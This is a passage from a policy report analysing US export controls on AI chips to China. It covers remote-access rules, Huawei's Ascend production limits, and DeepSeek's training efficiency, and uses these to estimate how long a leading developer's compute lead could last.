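Tan also worries that the cost of these checks could lead data centers to install Chinese chips instead, although China currently has few to spare for export.

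### Data centers in the United States

A Chinese company that loses access to chips in Johor may be able to rent replacements in Virginia. Selling chips to an American company for use in the United States is not an export, so section 744.24 does not apply. ChinaTalk expects the government to clarify this point, but the gap remained in early December.

Little is known about how much Chinese developers already rent in the United States. Tan suspects that they have preferred other countries because US agencies can collect intelligence more easily at home. American law lets the government obtain information from cloud providers about foreigners abroad. Moving to US data centers might do little to reduce a rival's compute, but the US government could learn more about what that rival is training.

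The Remote Access Security Act would close the gap by letting BIS regulate remote access to restricted chips, wherever the data center is. Providers would have to verify their customers and could face civil or criminal penalties. Michael Lawler, the Republican congressman who introduced the current bill, argued that existing controls let China "access our tech through the cloud", according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). The House passed a version in 2024 that stalled in the Senate. It passed the revised bill during the current Congress, but the bill had not become law by mid-November 2026. If the Senate doesn't pass it before this Congress ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

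The bill would also give the November rule a clearer legal basis. BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed new legal authority to control remote access, but then issued the rule without that authority. WilmerHale considers it unclear whether existing law allows everything in the rule.

Opponents of cloud controls argue that the United States should have kept them in reserve, to cut off rented compute quickly if Chinese AI became more threatening, because it can use that leverage only once. An early cutoff gives China more reason to develop its own chips, and Beijing could retaliate by restricting rare earths or magnets, of which China makes 93%.

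The argument for holding a cutoff in reserve has some merit for a developer that needs approval. An operator can disconnect a rented chip at any time, so a government could time the cutoff to coincide with a long review. But if the government waits, Chinese developers keep any models they train in the meantime. It would also have to act before the rival began its next large training run, and it might not know when that would be.

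### How much time the rule could buy

The lead-time formula gives a rough upper limit on how much ending these rentals would extend the leader's lead. If renting provides a fifth of a rival's compute and the rival can't replace any of it, ending the rentals adds about 1.5 months at g = 6. If it provides a third, the gain is 2.7 months. Both gains are close to the gain from ending smuggling, and both are shorter than a six-month approval process.

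The six months in ChinaTalk's title is its estimate of how much later Chinese developers will have a given amount of compute. If their compute doubles every year, a six-month delay means they have about 29% less than they otherwise would. The formula also includes the improvement in their algorithms during the delay, so at g = 6, having 29% less compute adds only about 2.3 months to the lead. ChinaTalk also says that the gap in capability is probably narrower than the gap in compute.

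The result also depends on enforcement. In ChinaTalk's model, each additional 10% of rented compute that the rule stops adds slightly more than a month to the delay in China's frontier compute by the end of 2028. At that rate, a six-month delay requires stopping a little over half of the rented compute. Generous licensing, a broad recommender exemption or undetected intermediaries could each reduce the share stopped below that level.

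No one has yet measured the rule's effects. As of early December 2026, it had been in force for less than three weeks, and the deadline for existing services was more than two months away. Oracle canceled Tencent's 100,000-chip lease before BIS released the rule, after US officials expressed concern. This suggests official pressure can stop a large deal with an American company, but it is weaker evidence of how operators in Johor will respond.

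## Chips made in China

If Chinese developers lose access to American chips, they will have to rely on chips made in China. Huawei's Ascend chips made up about half of the Chinese-designed AI chips sold in 2025. Huawei depends on SMIC, China's leading foundry, and CXMT, a memory maker that is starting to produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that Huawei's output that year would provide less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia's, mainly because Huawei can't get enough HBM.

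### From wafer to finished Ascend

An Ascend chip contains two logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, with memory beside them in the same package. A foundry makes many dies on one silicon wafer and then cuts them apart.

Export controls keep extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines out of China, so SMIC uses older-generation machines and exposes the same layer several times to draw fine patterns. The extra steps slow production, raise costs and add chances for error. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC's chips to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030.

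Low yields make large dies especially expensive. If defects occur at random, the share of dies without any defect is

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square millimeter and A is the die's area. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² phone chip with a 70% yield. The same defect density would give an 800 mm² die a yield of only 12%. By this formula, the 665 mm² dies in Huawei's Ascend 910C would have a yield of about 18%, and the 400 mm² dies in its newer Ascend 950 about 35%. The 70% is an assumption rather than SMIC's actual yield, but it shows why Huawei probably chose smaller dies. The price is a slower chip. The 950 performs about half as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, while the older 910C counts as almost 0.8 H100e.

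SMIC can probably still make more logic dies than Huawei can use. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, conservatively estimated SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 80,000 in 2027. If all of that capacity went to Huawei's Ascend AI chips, SMIC could make tens of millions of dies a year. Huawei needs about 3 million for the 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI expects it to make in 2026.

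HBM is much scarcer. Manufacturers make it by thinning ordinary memory dies, stacking eight or more of them and connecting them through tiny vertical channels. The United States restricted HBM exports to China in December 2024, but Chinese companies had already stockpiled roughly 13 million stacks. A 910C needs eight of these stacks, so the stockpile could supply at most about 1.6 million chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up what remains in 2026.

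| Stage | Chinese manufacturers | What the controls restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | SMIC | EUV machines; production of advanced AI chips at foreign foundries |
| High-bandwidth memory | CXMT and the smaller XMC | Foreign HBM; machines that fill the vertical channels and some that etch them |
| Packaging and bonding | JCET, Tongfu, Huatian | Very little |

Huawei plans to compensate for the lack of EUV by stacking logic dies in pairs, since China can still buy most bonding tools. It will start with phone chips, and the first stacked Ascend is due in 2030. Both dies in a stack have to work, so at the defect density in Epoch AI's example, only about 1% of stacks made from 800 mm² dies would work. Nvidia expects to ship stacked chips with much denser dies in 2028.

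### The dies that came from TSMC

Huawei's past AI chip sales overstate what Chinese factories can make. According to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI reports that Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers from TSMC in 2024 through Sophgo, which Epoch describes as a shell company. A teardown of a Huawei Ascend 910C found TSMC logic dies and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix.

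Three million dies would be enough for 1.5 million 910Cs, or almost 1.2 million H100e, if none failed during packaging. That is more compute than Huawei is likely to produce in 2026. A single lapse in enforcement therefore gave Huawei more than a year's supply of dies, its most advanced component, although it still needed memory to go with them.

### Estimates of Huawei's output

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output by adding up its sources of memory. The H100e figures below follow from each chip's arithmetic speed.

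| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

Huawei's total is about 880,000 H100e, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. Even at the ends of Epoch AI's confidence intervals that most favor Huawei, its output is only 6% of Nvidia's. Chips with Chinese HBM account for about a seventh of Huawei's total, and that share may be too high. In late November, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese manufacturer was producing HBM in volume yet. Huawei is shipping chips with its own brand of HBM but has not named the supplier.

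Epoch AI also calculates that if all of Huawei's memory were Chinese HBM, its output would rise to about 1 million H100e in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's. The calculation assumes that CXMT increases the wafers it devotes to HBM from 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 a month at the end of 2028, and that Huawei gets 65% to 75% of the HBM made from them.

The gap is the product of two factors. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese manufacturers can supply to Huawei, and its chips have 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, so the overall gap is 73 × 2.7, or almost 200. By 2028 the memory gap shrinks to 11, but Nvidia's chips improve so much that the gap in computing power per gigabyte grows to 9, which leaves an overall gap of about 100. More memory would therefore help Huawei less than one would expect from the current shortage.

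The 1% is too low as a forecast because it leaves out smuggled HBM and chips that use other memory, such as the 950PR, which makes up half of Huawei's 2026 units. Huawei's published plans don't include more chips of that kind, but it could change them. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. Comparing chips by arithmetic speed also understates how useful Ascend chips are for inference. Measured by memory bandwidth, Huawei's 2028 output in the scenario behind the 1% is 3.2% of Nvidia's.

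McGuire reached similar results in December 2025 by a simpler method, multiplying the number of chips by their performance. He deliberately used high numbers for Huawei: 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Huawei's output still came to about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. His chip count for 2025 was double the highest public estimate at the time, but it was close to the 812,000 that the research firm IDC later counted, according to Dir.bg's *Nvidia губи Китай*, a Bulgarian news report. His chip count for 2026 is still well above Epoch AI's.

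Neither estimate covers whole countries. Other Chinese designers sold about as many chips as Huawei in 2025, and Nvidia supplied about two-thirds of the world's AI compute. Accounting for the other companies by doubling Huawei's 2026 output and increasing Nvidia's by half changes little, and puts Chinese output at about 5% of American output. If Chinese developers had no other source of chips, this twentyfold disadvantage would give American developers a lead of about 20 months at g = 6. That is long enough for a one-year approval process, but the comparison uses new chips rather than all the chips in use, and countries rather than individual developers.

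### What Chinese data centers can do with them

Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had about 81,000 H100e by August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, which relies partly on satellite images of cooling equipment. That is 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which Epoch AI ranks as the world's largest AI data center. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028.

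Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a larger site with Huawei chips than Horinger. This site, in Inner Mongolia and possibly used by ByteDance, has an estimated 123,000 H100e. On paper, it could complete a frontier run that needs 100,000 H100e for 100 days, while Horinger would take about 123 days to complete the same run. Epoch AI projects that Ulanqab will grow to 388,000 H100e by the third quarter of 2027. The additional chips would equal about 30% of Huawei's 2026 output.

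Ascend chips are harder to use for training than their specifications suggest. DeepSeek's researchers found that a 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek returned to Nvidia chips. Part of the problem is that CANN, Huawei's software for programming the chips, is much less mature than Nvidia's.

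Training on Chinese chips is possible, however. Meituan, a food delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 of them, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. But DeepSeek plans to use Huawei's chips only for inference, though this could free its Nvidia chips for training. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek wants at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs for a new data center, half the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

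### A growing share of a constrained market

Chinese companies supplied about 41% of the AI chips sold in China in 2025, or 1.65 million out of 4 million. Nvidia's share was 55%, down from 95% before the controls. In December 2025, the research firm TrendForce forecast a Chinese share of about 50% for 2026. It has since raised the forecast to nearly 90%, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*.

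The 90% figure is hard to reconcile with IDC's count for the first half of 2026, which still gave Nvidia 34% of the market (Baptista and Pan, *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*). The firms probably count different chips. TrendForce expects Chinese companies to ship 5 million high-end chips in 2026, up 83%, which implies about 2.7 million in 2025, a million more than IDC counted. Nvidia's share is clearly falling, though its exact size is uncertain.

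A country's share of its own market can rise simply because it imports less. Suppose China makes 10 units of compute in a year and imports another 10, while the world makes 200. Chinese companies then have half of their home market and 5% of world production. If they make 16 units the next year while imports fall to 4 and world production doubles to 400, they have 80% of their home market but only 4% of world production.

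Nvidia's shipments to China fell from about 1.2 million chips in the first half of 2025 to 678,000 in the first half of 2026, while Huawei's rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000. Total shipments grew by only about 5%. Chinese chips mostly replaced imports, and many of them were slower than the chips Nvidia was selling elsewhere.

### Do the controls speed up self-sufficiency?

Critics argue that export controls force China to build the chip industry the controls are meant to hold back. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*, an article in the state-run Chinese newspaper Global Times, says tighter US controls are accelerating China's push for self-sufficiency. In 2025 a Huawei executive claimed that Chinese companies had largely overcome the restrictions on compute, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*.

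Huawei's orders are the best evidence for the critics. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that the company expects about $12 billion of AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, with orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. These customers also help Huawei find and fix problems in its software, CANN, as Nvidia's customers have done for Nvidia for years. If American chips were freely available, many of Huawei's customers would probably have less patience with CANN.

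CXMT's success is weaker evidence because a worldwide memory shortage raised prices for CXMT, SK Hynix and Samsung alike. CXMT's revenue rose more than sevenfold in a year to 118.7 billion yuan ($17.8 billion) in the third quarter of 2026. SK Hynix's operating profit also rose more than sevenfold, according to The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026), and Samsung's rose almost ninefold.

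Beijing also wanted its own chip industry long before the 2022 controls. CXMT was founded in 2016 and received government funding. King's College London notes that China adopted a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030. TSMC made Ascend chips for Huawei until the United States stopped it in 2020. McGuire thought Beijing's refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to obtain better chips, but Beijing's later limits on the H200 suggest that it also wants to protect demand for Chinese chips.

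The ban on Nvidia's chips sends customers to Huawei, but restrictions on EUV machines and HBM limit how many chips Huawei can make, and its suppliers can barely keep up with existing orders. Together, the controls have probably made China rely more on its own chips but left it with less compute overall. An approval-bound developer's lead depends on China having less compute.

CXMT will largely determine how long the shortage lasts. Morgan Stanley estimates that it could process 500,000 wafers a month by 2028, about 15% of the world's capacity for ordinary working memory (DRAM). In Epoch AI's scenario, CXMT uses a fifth of that, 100,000 wafers a month, for HBM. Chinese HBM would then support about eight times as much Huawei compute in 2028 as in 2026. But Huawei's total compute would be only slightly higher than in 2026, because most of the new HBM would replace the foreign stockpile and the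 slower memory Huawei uses today. The controls may therefore hurt Huawei most in 2027, when the stockpile is gone and CXMT is still expanding.

Futurum Group, a consultancy, estimates in *Escape Velocity* that China is one generation behind in HBM and will catch up around 2028, while Epoch AI puts the gap at two generations. Huawei also plans to present an HBM design with twice the data-connection density of the chips that Samsung and SK Hynix mass-produce, according to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026). The design would still have to become a product, and even if that product were technically equal to its competitors, Huawei would be short of HBM if CXMT couldn't make enough.

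### What would show that the controls no longer bind

The controls limit Chinese developers as long as those developers would have more compute without them. Evidence that this had changed would include teardowns that find SMIC dies and Chinese HBM in chips that Huawei sells by the million, an end to the large premiums Chinese buyers pay for Nvidia's chips, and developers training frontier models on Huawei's Ascend chips when they are free to use Nvidia's. A high market share for Chinese chips within China wouldn't be enough, because Beijing can raise that share by blocking imports.

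Huawei would have to increase its output quickly just to stay at 4% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce almost 100 million H100e in 2028. 4% of that would be nearly 4 million, about four times what Epoch AI thinks Chinese HBM could support.

Under the lead-time formula with g = 6, a year-long approval process requires a sixfold compute advantage. Limits on Chinese chipmaking would therefore stop protecting such a process once Chinese factories alone could supply about a sixth as much compute as American developers had. Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030 assumes that China processes 2 million DRAM wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100e a year, or 12% to 18% of Nvidia's expected output in 2028. It would reach a sixth of Nvidia's output only near the top of that range, and only if Nvidia's output stopped growing after 2028.

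The same output would be more than enough for any capability that takes a fixed amount of compute. Twelve million H100e could support 120 simultaneous training runs of 100,000 H100e each, so by then the controls could no longer stop Chinese developers from training a model of today's size.

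## Efficiency gains and the DeepSeek models

A developer that is short of chips can partly make up for the shortage by getting more out of each one. The best-known example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released the language model DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. DeepSeek reported that the model performed about as well as leading American models and that its training run cost $5.6 million. The release started a debate over whether export controls were working.

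### How DeepSeek trained V3

V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns during training. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the full training took 2.788 million hours of chip time on a cluster of 2,048 H800s. Nvidia designed the H800 for China as a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. Pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token, took 2.664 million of those hours and kept the cluster running for just under two months.

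Some people have doubted these figures, as *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) mentions, but they are consistent with each other. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each parameter the model uses. V3 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for any one token, so the total is

6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Spread over 2.664 million chip-hours, the training computation comes to about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip, or 35% of an H800's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. That rate is ordinary for a large training run. The calculation can't confirm how many chips DeepSeek used, but it shows that a model of this size didn't need more.

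V3 uses so few of its parameters at a time because of a design called mixture of experts. In an ordinary language model, every parameter helps process every token. V3 instead divides most of its parameters among many small networks, or "experts", and a router scores the experts for each token and picks eight. If the router kept choosing the same few experts, the chips holding the others would sit idle. To prevent this, DeepSeek adds a small correction to each expert's score, lowering the correction when the expert is overloaded and raising it when the expert is underused.

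A second technique, multi-head latent attention, mainly makes the finished model cheaper to run. As a model writes, it stores information about every earlier token to avoid recomputing it, which takes up a lot of a chip's memory when the text is long. V3 compresses each token's information into a much shorter list of numbers and reconstructs the rest when needed.

DeepSeek also did most of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit, which in theory doubles the speed. An 8-bit number can represent only a narrow range of values, so one unusually large value can ruin the accuracy of the others that share its scale. DeepSeek reduced this problem by giving each small group of numbers its own scale. It also moved partial sums into a 32-bit format at short intervals, because the H800 adds up 8-bit products too imprecisely. In tests on two smaller models, the training error stayed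 within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit arithmetic.

The remaining problem was communication between chips. V3's experts are spread over several servers, so chips constantly have to send tokens to each other, which would have taken about as long as the arithmetic. DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, avoids nearly all of this delay by splitting the work into pieces and sending the data for one piece while the chips compute another.

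DeepSeek also adapted V3 to the speeds of its links. Chips in the same server exchange data at 160 gigabytes per second, compared with 50 between servers. (Nvidia's figure of 400 for the H800 is the peak rate for both directions combined.) The router sends each token to at most four servers, and the faster links distribute it among the chips inside. DeepSeek saved enough memory to avoid splitting individual layers across chips, a common method that depends heavily on the links Nvidia had slowed down.

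### What the price leaves out

The $5.576 million figure is 2.788 million GPU hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek disclosed in its technical report that this excludes the cost of earlier research and experiments with architectures, algorithms and data. BofA later called the figure "misleading" for that reason, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*.

The tests of 8-bit arithmetic give an idea of how much compute experiments take. DeepSeek trained one test model on about a trillion tokens. The model was similar to DeepSeek-V2, which uses 21 billion parameters per token, so the run took roughly 4% as much compute as V3's pre-training. A comparison with 16-bit arithmetic needs two such runs, so one test of one design choice used about 8%.

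The price is also calculated as if the company rented its chips by the hour, whereas export controls restrict access to the chips themselves. V3 is weaker evidence against those controls than it first appears, because Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until October 2023. V3 shows what a skilled company could do with chips that the original rule allowed, but gives much less evidence of what the company could have done without them.

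In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. DeepSeek made it from V3 by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem with a checkable answer, such as a math question, many times, and training makes it more likely to produce the kinds of attempts that scored above the group's average. *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models, describes R1's reasoning as on par with OpenAI's o1, at a much lower training cost.

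DeepSeek later put the cost of R1's additional training at about $294,000, in a 2025 paper in *Nature*. That is about 5% of V3's training cost, but R1 would not exist without V3. The two models' costs are also hard to separate, because DeepSeek used an early R1-type model to improve V3's reasoning. The 5,000 chip-hours it lists for V3's post-training can hardly include those used to create that model.

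R1's low cost partly reflects its timing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that reasoning models had reached a "crossover point" at which several companies could temporarily produce good ones. Developers had only begun to scale up this kind of training, so a small budget could still produce large gains. He expected this period to end as developers spent more on the training.

### On the trend or ahead of it?

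Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months later, took a sixth of that. If the compute needed fell at a steady rate, it fell by a factor of 6^(12/21), or about 2.8, each year. V3 was also the better model, so the true gain was larger. The yearly factor is 4.1 if GPT-4's methods would have needed twice GPT-4's compute to match V3, and 5.2 if they would have needed three times as much.

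V3 looks far more exceptional next to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which came out only five months earlier, but mixture of experts, a technique that was already several years old, explains nearly all of the difference in GPU hours. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* points out that Llama took 30.84 million H100 hours to train, 11 times as many as V3, for comparable or worse performance. Llama also uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, 11 times as many as V3 uses, and Meta trained it on a similar amount of text. The difference in hours therefore reflects Meta's conservative design at least as much as DeepSeek's inventiveness.

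Amodei argued in an essay on 29 January 2025 that DeepSeek's V3 was an expected point on a long-running trend. Willison (2025) quotes him as saying that the field is "constantly coming up with ideas, large and small" that make models more efficient. According to Kowatek's *Anthropic's CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working*, he wrote that DeepSeek had come close to American models "7-10 months older" for much less money. McKay, in *Anthropic's CEO Defends U.S. Export Controls, Calls DeepSeek's Advances "Expected"*, reports that Amodei considered the controls essential to keeping America's lead. Amodei had an interest in this conclusion because Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and he was already campaigning for stronger controls.

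His own figures roughly support him. He put the training cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at a few tens of millions of dollars. If that means $30 million, Sonnet cost 5.4 times as much to train as V3. Over ten months, costs would fall about 2.5-fold if efficiency tripled every year and 4.5-fold if it grew sixfold every year. V3 was therefore somewhat cheaper than even the faster rate would imply, and a small difference in quality could account for the remaining gap.

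Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published on the same day as Amodei's essay, argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by pushing its engineers to use chips more efficiently. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* makes a more modest claim, that even the most effective hardware controls can't completely stop progress in the countries they target. That claim holds even if V3 was exactly on trend. If the compute needed for a given capability falls severalfold every year, a follower with far fewer chips will still produce a near-frontier model within a year or two.

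V3 looks to be near the fast end of the trend in efficiency gains. The surprise was that a Chinese company with a modest cluster was among the first to show such low costs.

### Why published rates differ

Estimates of how quickly efficiency improves vary widely. The first three rows of the table follow from figures that Pilz and colleagues collected, and the fourth is the comparison with GPT-4. The other rows are published estimates for language models.

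| What the estimate tracks | Yearly improvement |
|---|---|
| Compute to match an early image classifier, 2012–2019 | 1.7× |
| Compute to reach 93% accuracy on a standard image test, 2012–2022 | 2.5× |
| Price of matching GPT-3, 2020–2022 | 3.2× |
| Compute for V3 compared with GPT-4 | at least 2.8× |
| Language models, long-run trend | about 3× |
| Language models, later estimate | about 6×, with a wide range |
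| Catch-up progress | 16× to 60× |

The third row reflects cheaper hardware as well as better methods, so it overstates algorithmic progress. It also relies on a company's own claim to have matched GPT-3 for a tenth of the price.

The long-run trend for language models is based on how well they predict text. Epoch AI cites a range of 1.8 to 5.3 times a year, which means that the compute needed for a given quality of prediction halves every 5 to 14 months. Estimates based on tests of skills such as math and coding tend to be higher. Developers have learned to improve those skills after pre-training, through methods like R1's reinforcement learning, without making the model much better at predicting ordinary text.

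Catch-up progress is faster still because it is measured by comparing the first frontier model to reach a test score with the later model that matched it using the least training compute. The first model is rarely efficient, since its developer cares more about reaching the score than about saving compute. The later model is, by selection, one of the most efficient of its time. Its developer may also have trained it on a stronger model's outputs, a shortcut called distillation, or tuned it to well-known tests, so part of the measured gain may not carry over to other tasks.

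The catch-up rate matters most to an approval-bound developer because it affects how soon a rival can match an existing model. The higher estimates may exaggerate this rate, but the long-run trend of 3 times a year probably understates it.

### A moving lead and a fixed level of danger

Better efficiency does not necessarily erase the lead of the developer with the most compute. Pilz and colleagues distinguish an access effect, which lets more developers reach a given capability, from a performance effect, which lets the leader reach new ones.

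The simplest version of this argument assumes that everyone's spending stays constant and that new methods reach everyone equally. Dropping these assumptions mostly favors the leader, because large developers have increased their spending fastest and can afford the researchers who discover new methods and keep those methods secret.

The argument works for a lead that moves. Such a lead offers no protection against a capability that becomes dangerous at a fixed level, because everyone will eventually be able to afford the compute needed for it. The table shows both effects. The middle column gives the lead from a tenfold compute advantage, calculated with the lead-time formula and assuming that the follower's compute doubles every year. The right column gives the time until a developer could use 758 H100s for nine months to train a model with a dangerous capability that takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP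 today. A cluster of 758 H100s is the largest that a restricted Chinese company can rent abroad without triggering the November 2026 license requirement.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Lead from a tenfold compute advantage | Time until 758 H100s are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 15 months | 3.9 years |
| 6× | 11 months | 2.4 years |
| 16× | 8 months | 1.5 years |
| 60× | 6 months | 1 year |

At the fastest rate, a tenfold compute advantage barely makes up for a six-month approval process. The right column shows a more serious problem for chip controls, because their license thresholds are fixed too. A threshold that rules out a dangerous training run today could permit it within one to four years. To prevent that, BIS would have to keep lowering the threshold, which would affect more and more harmless users. The same arithmetic applies to unconstrained competitors outside China, who face no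 such limit and could train the model sooner.

Some dangerous capabilities may never have required much compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-3 around the same time. Pilz and colleagues suggest that similar tools could help someone develop biological weapons. Chip controls aimed at frontier training runs would not affect a project of that size.

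For larger models, the leader gets some warning because it usually encounters a dangerous capability first. Pilz and colleagues propose using that time to build defenses, such as AI tools that find and fix security holes before weaker models can exploit them. This works only where defense is feasible. For example, a better protein model may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a worse one.

### Do scarce chips lead to better methods?

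Export controls could partly defeat their own purpose if they push Chinese developers to find more efficient methods. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that efficiency is a much more central part of research at Chinese AI companies than at American ones, "largely out of necessity". He cited their heavy use of mixture of experts, forms of attention that need less compute, and low-precision arithmetic. He also attributed their shortage of compute partly to a lack of capital, so export controls can't account for all of the pressure to be efficient.

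Scarcity would weaken the controls only if it led Chinese developers to better methods than they would have found anyway, and if American developers were slow to adopt those methods. If a follower's effective compute otherwise grows sixfold a year, a method that doubles its efficiency shortens the lead by about 4.6 months, but only until the leader copies it. DeepSeek publishes its methods in detail, which makes them easy to copy, and Chan notes that American companies are also working on low-precision arithmetic. DualPipe would also be useful on H100s, since the links between H100 servers are also much slower than the links inside them.

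Publishing efficiency methods lets every unconstrained competitor with enough chips use them, wherever it is. Chip scarcity in China could therefore help developers that the controls were never meant to affect.

Finding better methods also takes compute. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* distinguishes advances that depend on large-scale compute from those that don't. A method that works equally well at every scale is easy to discover and test on a small model, but one that helps only at large scale requires experiments that a developer with few chips can't run. If most progress depends on large-scale compute, chip controls slow a rival's search for better methods as well as its training runs.

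DeepSeek's experience provides some evidence that small experiments can guide large training runs, but also that large runs can bring new problems. It tested V3's attention method and expert design in V2, a smaller model, and both worked well in the larger one. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports sudden jumps in the training error of V3's successor. Restarting from an earlier point solved the problem only temporarily. The researchers found two techniques that kept the training stable, but admit that they don't fully understand why these work. Without a good theory, a developer can't easily tell from small experiments whether such a fix will work in a much larger run.

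If efficiency gains depend on large experiments, a follower's efficiency will improve more slowly than the trend unless it can copy the leader's methods, so keeping those methods secret becomes more valuable. But nobody has measured how much past progress at frontier scale depended on large experiments, so it is unclear how much chip controls slow research.

DeepSeek's chief executive said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", so he doesn't seem to regard chip scarcity as an advantage.

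### DeepSeek-V4

In April 2026, DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in two sizes, Flash and Pro. The FLOP figures below cover only pre-training and use the same rule of six operations per active parameter per token.

| | V3 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Parameters used per token | 37 billion | 13 billion | 49 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 32 trillion | 33 trillion |
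| Pre-training FLOP | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 9.7 × 10^24 |

The two sizes of V4 illustrate both effects that Pilz and colleagues describe. V4-Flash took about a quarter less compute than V3, yet before post-training it beat V3.2, an updated model of the same size as V3, on 17 of the 24 tests in DeepSeek's comparison. V4-Pro combined the better methods with three times V3's compute and performed much better. Its pre-training still took less than half the compute of GPT-4, which was three years older and far less capable.

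V4's most distinctive savings come with very long texts. An ordinary model compares each new token with every earlier one, so the work per token grows with the length of the text. V4 alternates between two shortcuts. One merges the stored information for every four tokens into a single entry and consults only the most relevant entries, up to 1,024 in V4-Pro. The other merges every 128 tokens into one entry and consults all the entries. With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro uses 27% of V3.2's operations per new token and 10% of its memory for stored information.

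These savings matter most for serving customers and running AI agents on long tasks, where a chip shortage would otherwise limit how many users a developer can support. They help less with frontier training runs, because much of V4's training used shorter texts.

DeepSeek's training runs are also growing more slowly than the largest ones. Pre-training compute tripled in the 16 months from V3 to V4-Pro, a rate of about 2.25-fold a year. In Epoch AI's median scenario, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year. At those rates, DeepSeek's runs shrink by half every year relative to the largest, and its methods have to improve twice as fast as the leader's to stay level. The comparison is rough because DeepSeek's count leaves out post-training, which for V4 included reinforcement learning for more than ten specialist models whose skills DeepSeek then combined into a single model.

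A lack of chips seems to have contributed to the slower growth. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* quotes a Chinese report based on unnamed insiders, who said that V4 was late partly because DeepSeek was moving its training software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's Ascend. A serious training failure occurred during that period, in mid-2025. The insiders also said that DeepSeek had postponed work on images and video, mainly for lack of computing power and cash. These accounts fit DeepSeek's earlier trouble with Ascend, though the insiders may not know everything that happened.

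It is not clear which chips DeepSeek used to train the finished V4 model. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek said it had used Ascend chips, but Gizchina reported that the company had not disclosed the hardware. DeepSeek's technical report describes testing one of its communication methods on both Nvidia and Ascend chips, with speedups of 1.5 to 1.73 times for ordinary inference. This is good evidence that V4 can run on Ascend chips, but weak evidence that DeepSeek trained it on them. Until DeepSeek says more, V4 doesn't show that a developer can train a model without Nvidia chips.

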